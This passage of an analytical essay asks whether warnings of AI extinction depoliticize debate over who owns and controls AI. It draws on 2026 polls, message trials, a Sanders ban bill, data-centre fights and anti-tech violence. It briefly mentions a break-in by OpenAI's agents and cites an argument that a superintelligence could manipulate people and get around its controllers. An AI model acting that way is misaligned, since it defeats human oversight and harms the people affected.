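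They are advocates from the Seismic Foundation, the agency Blue State and the think tank Centre for Future Generations who want to mobilize the public for rules that would also reduce catastrophic risk. They write that early warnings of mortal danger moved them to act, so they probably didn't set out to show that such warnings fail with others. The method is a more serious weakness, because participants had to compare messages, and one theme would have come last even if all six had been very persuasive. The test also recorded which messages people preferred, not whether they signed petitions.

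The result for inequality fits poorly with post-political theory. Of the six themes, inequality is the closest to a conflict over who gains from AI, yet it was among the three that participants more often picked as least compelling. The exception was people aged 25 to 34, who responded to it most strongly. Job loss posed a similar problem for the theory in the focus groups. People cared deeply about losing work but rarely connected the threat to political action, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. Apocalyptic warnings weren't needed to turn this present harm into a private problem.

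Some participants did connect AI with class. Trippenbach and colleagues also report a June 2025 survey of about 2,000 people each in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. Respondents ranked AI low among public problems, but 57 percent worried about its effect on jobs and 60 percent about its effect on relationships. Poorer respondents were more worried than richer ones. Overall, 42 percent thought developers didn't have the public's interests and safety in mind, while 33 percent thought they did. In the follow-up focus groups, a Florida participant said of capitalism that "somebody has to be the have-nots for there to be the haves".

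A British trial measured action more directly. Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, had proposed it in Manifund's *How to mobilize people on AI risk experimental message testing* to help campaigners turn concern about AI into participation. According to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, an essay by a technology founder, the lab ran the randomized trial in March 2026 with 3,467 adults. On an index of willingness to act, messages about environmental harms scored 100, those about jobs 58 and those about human extinction 14, the lowest. More than a quarter of participants signed a real petition for AI regulation.

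Anger was the only emotion in the trial that predicted action. Mouffe's theory offers a possible explanation, since people are usually angry at someone, and a warning that doesn't trace the danger to a company or minister gives them nobody to be angry at. The trial didn't test this explanation, and extinction is also further off and harder to imagine than water shortages. The risks that worry people most may also not be the ones that move them to act. The Contentious Politics of AI Network's *Monthly contestation updates* (2026) reports that in research by the same lab, AI-enabled warfare caused the most concern.

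If most people ignore extinction warnings, the warnings can't distract them much, which fits Hoes and Gilardi's result. The warnings would also be less likely to depoliticize the general public. Any depoliticizing effect would have to come mainly through the officials, executives and funders who take the warnings seriously.

Campaigners are also learning to combine warnings about immediate harms and catastrophe. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups in which the most persuasive script began with jobs, data centres and harm to children, then moved to OpenAI's agents and the Hugging Face break-in, and finally to catastrophe. Its proposed remedies included giving citizens more say over data centres. Participants supported the proposed rules whether or not they worried about catastrophe, though one liberal woman asked who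 was "regulating the regulators". In an earlier round, warnings from company heads had persuaded liberals fairly well but not conservatives. The groups were small, the scripts were written to persuade, and nobody tested the catastrophe section alone.

### What divides optimists and pessimists

People who pay attention to extinction may still discuss it only as a technical question. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) examined this using interviews from the Lex Fridman podcast, which features many AI researchers and executives. They used language models to extract 1,943 conclusions about AI's risks and effects, along with the reasoning behind each, from episodes released between April 2018 and March 2026. Two human reviewers checked 200 of these chains of reasoning and had no reservations about 196.

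The models then paired optimists with pessimists and looked for the root of each disagreement, the point two speakers would still dispute if they agreed on everything that followed from it. On existential risk, 40.1 percent of roots concerned causes, such as whether good AI systems could contain bad ones, 25.7 percent concerned forecasts, and only 11.1 percent concerned values. For example, Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy both regard extinction as unacceptable but disagree about whether AI will improve slowly enough for safety measures to keep up.

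The same researchers found that values made up an even smaller share of the roots of disagreements about jobs, 6.7 percent. If talk of extinction made debate about AI technical, the debate about jobs should contain more argument over values. The finding on extinction is therefore weaker support for the post-political reading than it first appears, even though Mouffe reserves political conflict for choices that reason alone can't settle. Speakers argued most about values when discussing AI companions, and about a third of those disagreements concerned what people ought to want from a relationship.

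The podcast's guests are also a poor sample of the people with something at stake. The method would miss some political disagreements too, because it compares optimists with pessimists. The builder and the citizen who both estimate a 2 percent risk, but disagree about whether to take that risk, might not appear as opponents.

Koçak and colleagues worry that disputes over forecasts may "harden into conflicts of identity and value", which evidence can't resolve. Mouffe would share their worry about conflicts of identity but not about conflicts of value, because she thinks identities harden when people can't fight over their values.

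### Parliaments, newsrooms and funders

Extinction warnings could also distract an institution without changing its members' minds about which harms matter. A parliamentary committee that spends its one AI hearing on superintelligence has no time left for hiring software, even if every member thinks it is important. In a review of research, *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) treats Hoes and Gilardi's result as evidence against distraction in individuals, but leaves open the effects on institutional agendas, funding and regulators' attention. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential policy agendas can make documented harms less visible.

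*Meeting the Coming Wave* (2026) analyses what politicians in 33 parliaments say about AI and work. Lost jobs and income made up 53.1 percent of what they said about threats, and control over workers, which is closer to a conflict over power, made up 19.5 percent. When they discussed regulation, the most common subject was protecting copyright and creative work, at 36.1 percent. So legislators haven't forgotten present harms. But the study covers only AI and work, and its figures can't show whether politicians would have said more about that subject without the extinction warnings.

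There is less evidence about news coverage. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025), a study of how news media in different countries cover AI's dangers, notes that earlier researchers had not explored how the debate about AI risk becomes politicized. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026) reports that there is still relatively little large-scale research on public discussion of AI. A useful study would follow the same newspapers from 2022 onwards and compare how often articles about extinction and articles about other harms mention who owns the systems.

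Extinction warnings did not stop funders from supporting work on AI's present harms in 2023. The Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $1.33 million over three years that August, compared with $570,000 over five years in 2021. In November, ten American philanthropies said they would give more than $200 million to efforts focused on present harms. These funders might have given even more without the warnings, or the warnings might have prompted them to give. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), a philosophical analysis, also finds the distraction argument largely unsupported.

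Specialists also still notice the concentration of power. In the Delphi study, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, experts each chose their top three concerns from 24 risks. The centralization of power was among the top three for 23.5 percent of them, almost twice the 12.5 percent expected from random choices. Only weapons and cyberattacks ranked higher, at 26.8 percent.

### A test of the post-political claim

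None of these studies tests whether people who hear about extinction stop thinking of AI as a matter of ownership and control. An experiment could test this by separately varying the danger an article describes and whether it includes an opponent. Four groups would read articles of equal length, and a control group would read a neutral article about how engineers make computer chips.

| | Nobody named | Decision-makers named |
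|---|---|---|
| Extinction | AI could wipe out humanity | The same danger, with the companies and investors that chose to build the systems |
| Job losses | AI could replace millions of workers | The same danger, with the companies and investors that chose to build the systems |

Participants would read a new article of the same type every week for six weeks, then answer questions a week later and again after three months. The measures would follow the signs of post-politics drawn from Mouffe and Žižek:

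- **Opponents.** Participants would first write down who, if anyone, was responsible for the danger. They would then choose from a list. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) offers a model, with a question that lets people blame the user, the developer or deployer, or the AI system itself. The list would need to add investors, governments and nobody.
- **Ownership.** Participants would propose remedies in their own words before seeing any options. Coders who didn't know which articles a person had read would count proposals for public ownership, breaking up companies or giving workers a say.
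- **Who decides.** Participants would divide 100 points among experts, companies, elected politicians and a public vote. They would also say whether the right level of risk has a correct answer that experts could find.
- **Action.** Participants could sign a real petition for more safety research, one for public control of AI companies, both or neither.

If Swyngedouw is right, people who read an article about extinction that names no opponent will propose changes in ownership less often than the control group, which reads a neutral article, and less often than people who read an article about job losses that names no opponent. If the extinction and job-loss articles reduce such proposals equally, the missing opponent is the likelier cause, and the extinction theme has no added effect. If extinction articles that name the companies lead to more such proposals than the neutral article does,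 apocalyptic talk can politicize readers.

The experiment would need fairly large groups. Suppose that 20 percent of the control group propose a change in ownership and that the extinction article lowers this to 15 percent. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level, each group needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.20 × 0.80 + 0.15 × 0.85) / 0.05² ≈ 900 people.

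Five groups would need 4,500 people, slightly fewer than Hoes and Gilardi recruited for Study 3. If a third of participants dropped out over the weeks, researchers would have to recruit about 6,750.

A survey can't really test Rancière's claim about people without standing, because inviting data labellers to take part already gives them standing. Researchers could instead record discussion groups that include labellers without introducing them as experts or victims, and see whether the other participants take up the labellers' proposals less often after reading extinction warnings.

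The effect may also be strongest among people who rarely answer online surveys. Researchers could give the same articles to parliamentary staff and foundation officers, then ask them to draft a hearing agenda or divide a grant budget. Few would agree to take part, but their choices would help show whether the warnings change institutions' agendas even if the public's worries stay the same.

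## Conflict over who controls AI since the extinction warnings

Nobody has run that experiment, but American politics in 2026 allows a rougher test, because warnings of extinction reached very many people that September. If a shared threat removes conflict over control, the people who took the warnings seriously should have named no opponents, left ownership unchallenged, handed decisions to experts and listened to nobody who lacked standing. A few episodes can't show what the warnings caused, and these are prominent partly because people were fighting, which biases the test against Swyngedouw. But they can show whether fear of extinction and conflict over control occur together, which we wouldn't expect if his argument were right.

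### A resignation from Anthropic

On 8 September Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had worked at OpenAI, resigned and wrote on X that the people building AI sincerely believed it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". The post had more than 100 million views within days, according to Lichtenberg's *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (2026). A similar post by Jan Leike, who left OpenAI in 2024, had 6.1 million views.

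Coxon accused Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". He called the race "a hubristic gamble that should not be launched from a private company's Slack", meaning its internal chat (Euronews, 2026). He was objecting to who decides, and that objection would hold even if the risk were much lower than he thinks. He was gentler about his former colleagues, who he said felt trapped because less careful developers would replace anyone who slowed down.

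Fortune (2026) notes that sceptics have long suspected such warnings are meant to make AI products seem all-powerful. Coxon fits that suspicion poorly, because he left two months before any of his shares would have vested (Axios, *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, 2026). He wrote in his post that many executives soften their language for the press and express more fear in private (quoted in Axios, *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*, 2026). O'Sullivan's argument that warnings are a strategy for power was about those executives, not people who quit.

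But Anthropic was an awkward opponent because it partly agreed. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science team, publicly backed Coxon. According to The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it*, a spokesperson said the company had always been open about AI's unprecedented risks as well as its benefits.

US senators from both sides responded within about two days. Ted Cruz, a Republican, called the risk "scary as hell", and Bernie Sanders, an independent who votes with the Democrats, repeated his call for a pause and a ban. They agreed only that the risk was frightening. In 2025 Cruz had pushed for a ten-year freeze on state AI laws, which the Senate rejected 99 to 1. The consumer group Public Citizen did name opponents, blaming corporations for failing to guarantee safety and Congress for failing to pass safeguards. It also said that voluntary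 pauses were not enough.

Coxon's credibility came from his expertise, but he used that credibility to argue that people like his colleagues shouldn't make the decision alone. The remedies proposed afterwards were pauses, bans and, from a former minister in Britain, a treaty. All of them would limit what companies may do with their property without changing who owns it. The speakers were researchers, politicians and professional campaigners, and almost everyone else only watched.

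In an open letter from July, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies, including Anthropic co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist, asked the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. The letter was closer to the 2023 sentence on extinction than to Coxon's accusation, because it was a request for protection that the companies' own leaders could sign. The accusation spread much further than the letter, but Lichtenberg attributes this mostly to timing, and nobody has shown that it spread further because it named opponents.

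### What the superintelligence ban would change

Sanders and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September. That was five days before Coxon resigned, so his post can't have prompted it. They published the bill's text on 23 September.

Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence as AI that matches or exceeds human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. This is a lower bar than usual, since matching human performance is enough. The bill would permanently ban such systems and pause other advanced AI development until a new cabinet department had written safety rules. People who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face a "corporate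 death penalty", which usually means dissolution.

The bill also covers systems with "precursor" traits. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), a critical article in a libertarian magazine, reports that the bill lists six traits that "could lead to" superintelligence and would bar anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with even one of them. The first is the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. Since the sponsors say today's models can already automate such research, Reason concludes that the bill would outlaw products the leading companies have now. Casar says it wouldn't pause all AI. But if Reason's reading is right, the ban would hurt these companies much more than a ban on something nobody has built, because some of their most valuable property would become illegal to own.

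The bill's sponsors name their opponents. In Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, the senator says that the future of humanity can't be left to "a handful of Big Tech oligarchs". Swyngedouw expects people who speak for humanity to lose sight of such opponents, but Sanders mentions both humanity and the oligarchs in one sentence. *Bernie Sanders, Greg Casar call for ban on artificial superintelligence* (Dahlkamp and Brugger, 2026) reports that Casar wants Democrats to become "AI populists". He means a party that sides with working people against billionaires, which is nearly the reverse of populism in Swyngedouw's sense. Some AI company staff also support the bill, including a safety researcher at OpenAI and an engineer at Google DeepMind, according to Associated Press' *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''*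 (2026).

The summary of the ban doesn't mention ownership, but three months earlier Sanders had proposed giving the public a stake in the largest AI companies. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* describes a one-time tax that would take 50 percent of these companies' stock. A seven-member commission would hold the shares and use their voting rights to block decisions that hurt the public. Companies with both AI and other businesses would have to separate the two. A 5 percent dividend on $7 trillion would be $350 billion a year, or a little over $1,000 for each American.

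Sanders, the senator who did most to bring the risk of extinction before Congress, also wants the public to own half the AI industry. He defended the ownership bill mainly by citing jobs, privacy, mental health and AI companies' use of collective knowledge, but defended the ban mainly by citing loss of control. A defender of Swyngedouw could say that fear of extinction leads to prohibitions and only the older arguments about fairness lead to claims on property. But legislators often split their demands for tactical reasons, and Sanders said in June that public ownership would let Americans slow AI down.

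The two bills could also work against each other, because citizens who share in the profits have a reason to accept more risk. Alaskans, whose state Sanders cites as a model, receive an annual payment from a fund built on oil money, which encourages them to support continued drilling. The commission could vote to slow the companies down, but the president would nominate its members, and a president who wanted to race China might pick people who would vote to speed the companies up.

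Republican Senator Josh Hawley had raised public ownership earlier, in a bill about catastrophic risk. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), which he sponsored with a Democratic colleague, would create a testing programme in the Department of Energy and have officials draw up options for managing superintelligence, including nationalization. The bill only requests options, but on Žižek's account a change of ownership this drastic shouldn't appear in a bill on extinction risk.

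Experts would gain some power under the ban. A board of AI specialists would advise the new department, and companies would have to submit plans before developing advanced systems and get approval before releasing them. But Congress itself would settle the largest question of value, by deciding that no chance of a good outcome justifies building a superintelligence. Sanders says the American people must determine the future, yet in the summary the advisory seats all go to experts, with none for data workers or people who live beside data centres.

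The bill has little chance of passing a Republican Congress, and even some people who fear superintelligence hesitate to support it. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) quotes the head of the Alliance for Secure AI, who praised the sponsors but preferred "a more measured approach". In November Casar suggested a "skinny bill" that would only stop AI from repeatedly building better AI, and thought it might attract Republicans. He may be right, but the narrower bill would probably leave out the pause and the new department.

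### Data centres

The fight over data centres started before Coxon's post and mostly for other reasons. Lichtenberg cites three opinion trackers, all of which found that a majority of Americans turned against data centres in February and March 2026. In a later Reuters/Ipsos survey, 77 percent of respondents worried about higher electricity rates. Data Center Watch, which follows local disputes, counted at least 75 projects, worth about $130 billion, that opponents blocked or delayed in the first quarter. Over the summer the governors of Texas and Pennsylvania, a Republican and a Democrat who had both welcomed the industry, moved to pause or restrict it.

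National politicians then linked the extinction warnings to these disputes. On 25 March Sanders introduced the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), whose findings begin with warnings of catastrophe from experts and industry leaders. The bill would halt data center construction until Congress passed a law to protect working families, privacy, civil rights and the future of humanity from harmful AI products. The halt would give the public leverage over the companies that need the data centers. His office's announcement, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, cites remarks by Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei in favour of slowing down.

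The right replied with a conventional economic argument. Reason (2026) noted that the summary of the moratorium bill names five Big Tech owners as those who stand to gain, and objected that AI companies profit only by selling something customers value more than its price. Mouffe would recognize this as politics, because the two sides disagree about who benefits from private investment and each offers voters a different policy.

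In the United States in 2026, concern about rogue AI and concern about resources grew together, which fits poorly with Luccioni and LaCroix's worry that the first pushes aside the second. Lichtenberg suggests that the influence ran the other way, with anger about data centres giving Coxon an audience that Geoffrey Hinton didn't have in 2023. This explanation also rests on the order of events, and a third cause, such as layoffs or the break-in by OpenAI's agents, could have increased both concerns. Lichtenberg also considers an "availability cascade", Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's term for a claim that seems more plausible the more often people hear it, whether or not it is true.

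The data-centre disputes come closest to what Rancière means by politics, because residents forced their way into decisions that developers and utilities had expected to make without them. Luccioni and LaCroix mention Colossus 1, a data centre where pollution from the gas turbines used by Musk's company xAI led to protests and a lawsuit. But a town that refuses a data centre mostly just keeps it out of that town, since the developer can try the next county. Sanders turned the local complaints into a dispute over who should decide on AI at all, but as a senator he already had the standing that the residents lacked.

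### Trump and the guardrails

On 14 September, six days after Coxon's post, President Donald Trump called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported. Roll Call reported that at the United Nations the following week, he attacked a "globalist scheme to control" AI and said that whoever wins superintelligence wins. The Washington Examiner reported on 4 October that he had announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force, led by the director of national intelligence. According to Reuters, he told reporters in early November that he didn't "mind guardrails" as long as they didn't leave the United States far behind China. Bloomberg reported that on 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation".

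In Swyngedouw's account, leaders typically announce a catastrophe to get permission to manage it. Trump instead denied the catastrophe at first and later accepted very little management of it. An elected politician overruling experts is evidence against the claim that experts rule, though a task force under an intelligence chief may move decisions to officials the public can't easily watch. Trump does name opponents, but he treats "globalists" and China as enemies to defeat rather than adversaries with a legitimate case, which Žižek calls ultra-politics.

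Trump's position also blurs the line that Sanders wants to draw between the public and the companies. The Associated Press notes that Trump's resistance to oversight put him at odds with Amodei, Musk and Sam Altman. Voters who want more rules therefore have several of Sanders's "oligarchs" as allies. On ownership, Trump is closer to Sanders than one would expect. Tom's Hardware's *Bernie Sanders files bill proposing 50% public ownership of US AI firms* reports that Vice President JD Vance said Trump supports giving Americans a stake in AI companies, though he prefers "pre-distribution" to handing out cash. A stake without voting rights would change who gains from AI but leave the companies' owners in charge.

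Trump's change of tone was small, and the midterm elections, the Chinese president's visit in September and the run of incidents with AI agents could explain it just as well as Coxon or the polls.

| Sign of depoliticization | Coxon's resignation | Superintelligence ban | Data centres | Trump |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No opponents named | Absent | Absent | Absent | Present (enemies only) |
| Ownership and control off the table | Partly present | Partly present | Partly present | Partly present |
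| Decisions pass to experts | Absent | Partly present | Absent | Partly present |
| People without standing kept out | Present | Present | Partly present | Present |

The prediction is least accurate about opponents, since the only speaker in these episodes who named no legitimate adversary also called the danger a hoax. It is most accurate about standing, but that result has little to do with extinction, because Congress seldom gives people like the Nairobi moderators a place in any debate. It is partly accurate about ownership, since people fought openly over what companies may do and rather less over who should own them. A defender could still say that none of this was properly political, but would then have to explain why a bill to transfer half the shares doesn't count as political.

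### What the majorities agree on

AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, published on 8 October, reports a poll in which 64 percent of American adults, including majorities of Republicans and Democrats, said AI was developing too fast and 8 percent said too slowly. In November, Our World in Data's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* compared five surveys and found more negative than positive views in each. The comparison includes a September Quinnipiac poll in which 73 percent were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

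These answers fit either a post-political consensus or a majority against particular companies. Someone who wants Anthropic in public ownership and someone who only wants better testing can both say that AI is moving too fast. The polls on data centres are a little more informative, because they concern something a developer might build nearby. Lichtenberg reports that at least 71 percent opposed a local data centre in surveys by Gallup and by the Economist and YouGov. But a respondent may be objecting to the electricity bill and have no opinion on who should control AI. The 2025 poll question about concentrated power as a reason not to build superhuman AI came closer to measuring views on control. Pollsters would need to ask, before offering a list of answers, who is to blame and who should decide.

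In the autumn of 2026, voters largely agreed that AI was moving too fast, but their leaders disagreed about what to do. The president opposed robust regulation, progressives wanted a ban, and Congress couldn't agree even on much milder rules. This doesn't fit the theory, which predicts that leaders will agree and voters will lack an alternative. The voters' shared unease may not last. YouGov found that fear of extinction has risen steeply among liberals but hardly at all among conservatives, which suggests that AI could become another issue that divides the parties.

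### Attacks on people and buildings

Mouffe predicted that conflict without a legitimate outlet would turn into moral condemnation or violence. Condemnation was common in 2026, but it doesn't fit her pattern well. She had in mind parties that condemn outsiders because they no longer disagree with each other about policy. Sanders, however, attacks "oligarchs" and also proposes to tax, restrain and imprison them.

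The conflict also involved violence. In April a man threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's home in San Francisco and tried to break into OpenAI's headquarters. *Less Apocalyptic Rhetoric Can Help Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence* (Abrams, 2026) reports that the suspect had earlier told podcast reporters that AI would probably end the human race, and that a manifesto listed AI leaders to kill. Luccioni and LaCroix mention that activists threw acid-filled balloons at a data centre under construction in Amsterdam, and that vandals left the words "BURN THE DATA CENTERS" on the walls of Mila, an AI research institute in Montréal.

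Abrams, who studies extremism at George Washington University, blames apocalyptic language. She argues that people who expect the end of the world tolerate more risk and feel less bound by ordinary ethics, and she asks company leaders to describe the dangers soberly. Her remedy is almost the opposite of Mouffe's, which would be to allow more open conflict. Her argument is also hard to reconcile with Swyngedouw's view that apocalyptic talk makes people passive.

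Abrams's own figures show that apocalyptic belief alone explains little of the violence. She cites a 2022 poll in which nearly 40 percent of Americans, about 100 million adults, thought they were living in the end times. Almost none of them attack anyone. She also cites the Zizians, a small group linked to six deaths, whose leader came to see AI as a threat to humanity. One of the dead was a California landlord who had been in a dispute with members over unpaid rent, so fear of AI can't account for all the violence.

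Mouffe's explanation doesn't fit the dates well. When Altman's home was attacked, a moratorium bill was before the Senate and residents had just stopped or delayed dozens of data centres. The conflict had more outlets than at any time since the first warnings. Ted Kaczynski, the anti-technology bomber whom Abrams also discusses, began his attacks in 1978, well before the consensus that Mouffe describes. Her defenders could answer that the bill was never going to pass, and that a slow outlet is useless to someone who expects extinction within a few years. That is plausible, but the short deadline then explains much of the violence, which brings the explanation closer to Abrams's.

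The attacks in Amsterdam and Montréal may have had still other causes. The slogan at Mila concerned data centres, not extinction. Luccioni also photographed graffiti in Montréal that called for "social war on the smart city" beside an anarchist symbol. Anarchists generally reject elections, so a party with a bolder programme would probably not have won them over.

Data centres would allow a fairer test of Mouffe's prediction. Researchers could count threats and sabotage in towns where residents had a real say over a project and in similar towns where a state government overrode them. If she is right, the second group should have more. Attacks are so rare that the study would need many towns and several years, and researchers would learn little from it about a man who acts alone.

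## Conflict and coordination if the danger is real

Warnings about superintelligence could depoliticize AI and still be correct, just as a fire alarm ends a parliamentary debate whether or not the building is burning. Critics often conflate the claims that the danger is unreal, that talk of it serves the powerful, and that talk of it closes off choices, but each claim needs its own evidence.

Some commentators do keep them apart. Samrat X and Sharma (2026), in *The men building AI want us to fear it*, suggest that Amodei, Altman and Musk may have selfish reasons for backing calls to slow down, but add that dismissing the danger could be catastrophic. O'Sullivan mainly supports the claim about power. Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*, is closer to the claim about choices and argues that the language of superintelligence misdirects public concern. Sinha writes that safety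 fears "completely hijacked" policy conversations in September 2026, and that this has happened about once a year since the pause letter. But fears that return every year must also fade in between, so they may not distract people for long.

Motives have a limited bearing on whether the danger is real. A roofer who says your roof leaks would profit from repairing it, which is a reason to discount the roofer's word, but a wet patch on the ceiling is evidence whoever points it out. There is similar reason to discount a company's private assurance that its unreleased model is frightening, but not MIRI's argument about goals and resources, which anyone can examine. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, adds that nobody can write off belief in imminent superintelligence as the work of charlatans, since many well-informed people hold it. Their agreement doesn't settle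 the question, because well-informed people have often been wrong together.

The psychologist Steven Pinker disputes the danger itself. In *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026), he separates AI safety from AI doom, and in 2019 he answered fears of an all-powerful, malevolent computer with "don't build one." *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* sets out a longer version of this argument. Before a superintelligence could kill everyone, people would have to build it, give it control of resources, automate the economy, let it near weapons and fail to switch it off, and they could stop at any of these points. The paper replies that most of the later points offer little protection, because a superintelligence could earn money, manipulate people and get around those trying to control it.

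That leaves the decision to build, and Pinker assumes that whoever makes it will take his advice. So even an argument that the danger is exaggerated depends on who has the power to decide against building.

### The distraction argument, premise by premise

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* also reconstructs the distraction argument, which critics have mostly made in newspapers and blogs. Its premises are that talk of existential risk has four effects and that, if it has them, it distracts people from the harm AI does now. The conclusion follows from the premises, so the paper tests them by examining whether each effect occurs, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it would distract anyone.

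| Supposed effect | Does it occur? | Does the talk cause it? | Would it distract? |
|---|---|---|---|
| More hype and investment | Yes: funding for generative AI rose nearly eightfold, to $25.2 billion | No evidence; ChatGPT is a simpler explanation | Not shown |
| Executives dominate policy debates and ask to regulate themselves | Partly; academics and others are also prominent | Probably not; executives dominate in other industries too | It could |
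| Companies steer discussion towards future risks | Limited evidence | Companies seem to use other tactics, such as restrictive staff agreements | Somewhat |
| Politicians concentrate on future AI | Recent laws suggest otherwise | The evidence points the other way | In principle |

The second premise is no stronger, because attention isn't always a fixed quantity and worry about one danger can make people notice others. The paper does acknowledge some trade-offs. For example, removing biased material from training data may greatly improve fairness but do nothing to prevent a catastrophe.

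Some of this evidence is out of date. The paper cites Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, who signed laws against deepfakes in 2024 but vetoed a bill on catastrophic risk. In autumn 2025 he signed a catastrophic risk bill, SB 53, as well as rules for companion chatbots, so the legislature had managed to deal with both catastrophic risk and more immediate harms. Risto Uuk, who co-wrote the paper, works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter and so has an interest in the answer.

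The paper also treats causes too hastily. Executives were powerful before anyone discussed extinction, but talk of extinction could still make their power harder to challenge. Similarly, a housing shortage makes it harder for tenants to leave a landlord who was already wealthy.

The distraction argument concerns only where people direct their attention, so even if it were correct, it couldn't show that superintelligence is harmless. Refuting it wouldn't answer Swyngedouw either, because he objects to how people treat a problem once they notice it.

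### How much evidence a grave risk needs

In 2023, Nature's editors told readers to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". The philosopher Huw Price, a co-founder of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, thought they had forgotten a basic rule of safety. In *Big bang, low bar*, Price (2024) says that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the more improbable it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. An emergency room admits many people with chest pain who turn out to be well, because sending home someone having a heart attack is much worse than admitting someone healthy. Criminal courts accept the opposite kind of error, because they most want to avoid convicting an innocent person.

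Price uses the space shuttle Challenger as his main example. The night before its launch in January 1986, engineers at the company that supplied its booster rockets argued for hours that the cold could make the rubber seals fail. Managers overruled them, and seven people died. NASA's management had aimed for one catastrophic failure in 100,000 launches, while its engineers put the risk at about one in 100. For AI, Price suggests the much stricter standard of commercial aviation, which has about one serious accident in 10 million flights. He treats that rate as a rough upper limit on acceptable risk to the species. LeCun's estimate of less than 0.01 percent could still be up to a thousand times that limit.

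Price concludes that people who want to set the danger aside have a much heavier burden of proof than people who want to investigate it. He says Nature couldn't have had the expertise to be so sure. This is a good reply to the editorial, but nobody could show that a new technology has less than a one in 10 million chance of disaster, so requiring such proof before permitting a technology would forbid a great many of them. Philosophers call a related problem Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger persuades you to hand over your wallet by promising a huge reward that you can't quite rule out. Price answers that the probabilities experts give for AI are far from tiny. That is true of many experts, but his case then depends on estimates that vary enormously.

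His rule also sets a different bar for each response. Suppose that a catastrophe with probability p would cost L, and that a response costing C would remove a fraction e of the risk. The response is worthwhile if

p × e × L > C, which rearranges to p > C / (e × L).

If L is 1,000, as in the example of the builder and the citizen, a research programme that costs 0.01 and removes a tenth of the risk is worthwhile if p is above 0.01 percent. A pause that costs 5 and removes half the risk is worthwhile only if p is above 1 percent. A permanent police state that costs 300 and also removes half the risk is worthwhile only if p is above 60 percent. Someone who accepts the AI researchers' median of 5 percent should therefore support the research and the pause but oppose the police state.

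The figures for how bad each outcome would be are invented, and people would disagree about them. Someone who has lived under a secret police may rate a police state as far worse than someone who hasn't would. The low bar justifies attention, and Price asks for little more than that, but a campaigner who uses it to justify drastic measures skips the part of the calculation where people's values differ most.

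In the Challenger case, Price blames managers for overruling experts, which suggests giving experts more authority. But the astronauts, who had the most to lose, didn't know about the argument over the seals. A rule that let them refuse to fly would have used the engineers' knowledge without leaving the decision to engineers or managers.

### Should AI risk become a party issue?

Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, list politicization among the social conditions that could make a catastrophe more likely. They mean that arguments about the danger become tightly linked to political ideologies, as beliefs about climate change have in the United States. People then judge a warning by who gives it, and scientists may soften their findings to avoid looking alarmist or partisan. Critch and Krueger also worry that after too many false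 alarms, the public would ignore a real one. They recommend checking whether AI researchers feel free to speak honestly and whether public opinion matches expert consensus. The second check doesn't work yet, because AI experts have no consensus.

Mouffe holds almost the opposite view. She argues that when parties don't offer alternatives, citizens have no democratic choice, and the suppressed conflict returns in uglier forms.

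To make their case, Critch and Krueger would have to show that countries handle a danger worse when parties disagree about it. Climate policy gives some support for this. Britain's emissions roughly halved between 1990 and 2023, while its main parties mostly agreed on climate policy, though the decline of coal and heavy industry explains part of the fall. In the United States, a Republican Congress cut back many of the clean energy subsidies that Democrats had passed alone three years earlier. Mouffe would have to show that giving voters a real choice leads to policies that last, or at least to less bitterness. The Conservative promise to repeal Britain's Climate Change Act supports her case because it shows that agreement between party leaders can break down too.

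The two views would be compatible if parties could agree about the evidence and fight over the remedy. Mouffe's view requires only the fight over the remedy, and most of the harm Critch and Krueger describe comes from distorted beliefs about the evidence. But people's beliefs about a danger are hard to separate from their opinions of the remedy. In 2014 the psychologists Troy Campbell and Aaron Kay reported an experiment in which 55 percent of Republicans accepted a forecast of rising temperatures when the proposed remedy was the free market, compared with 22 percent when it was regulation. If Americans hear about AI risk mainly as Bernie Sanders's reason for taking half of a company's shares into public ownership, many opponents of the idea will probably decide that the risk is small.

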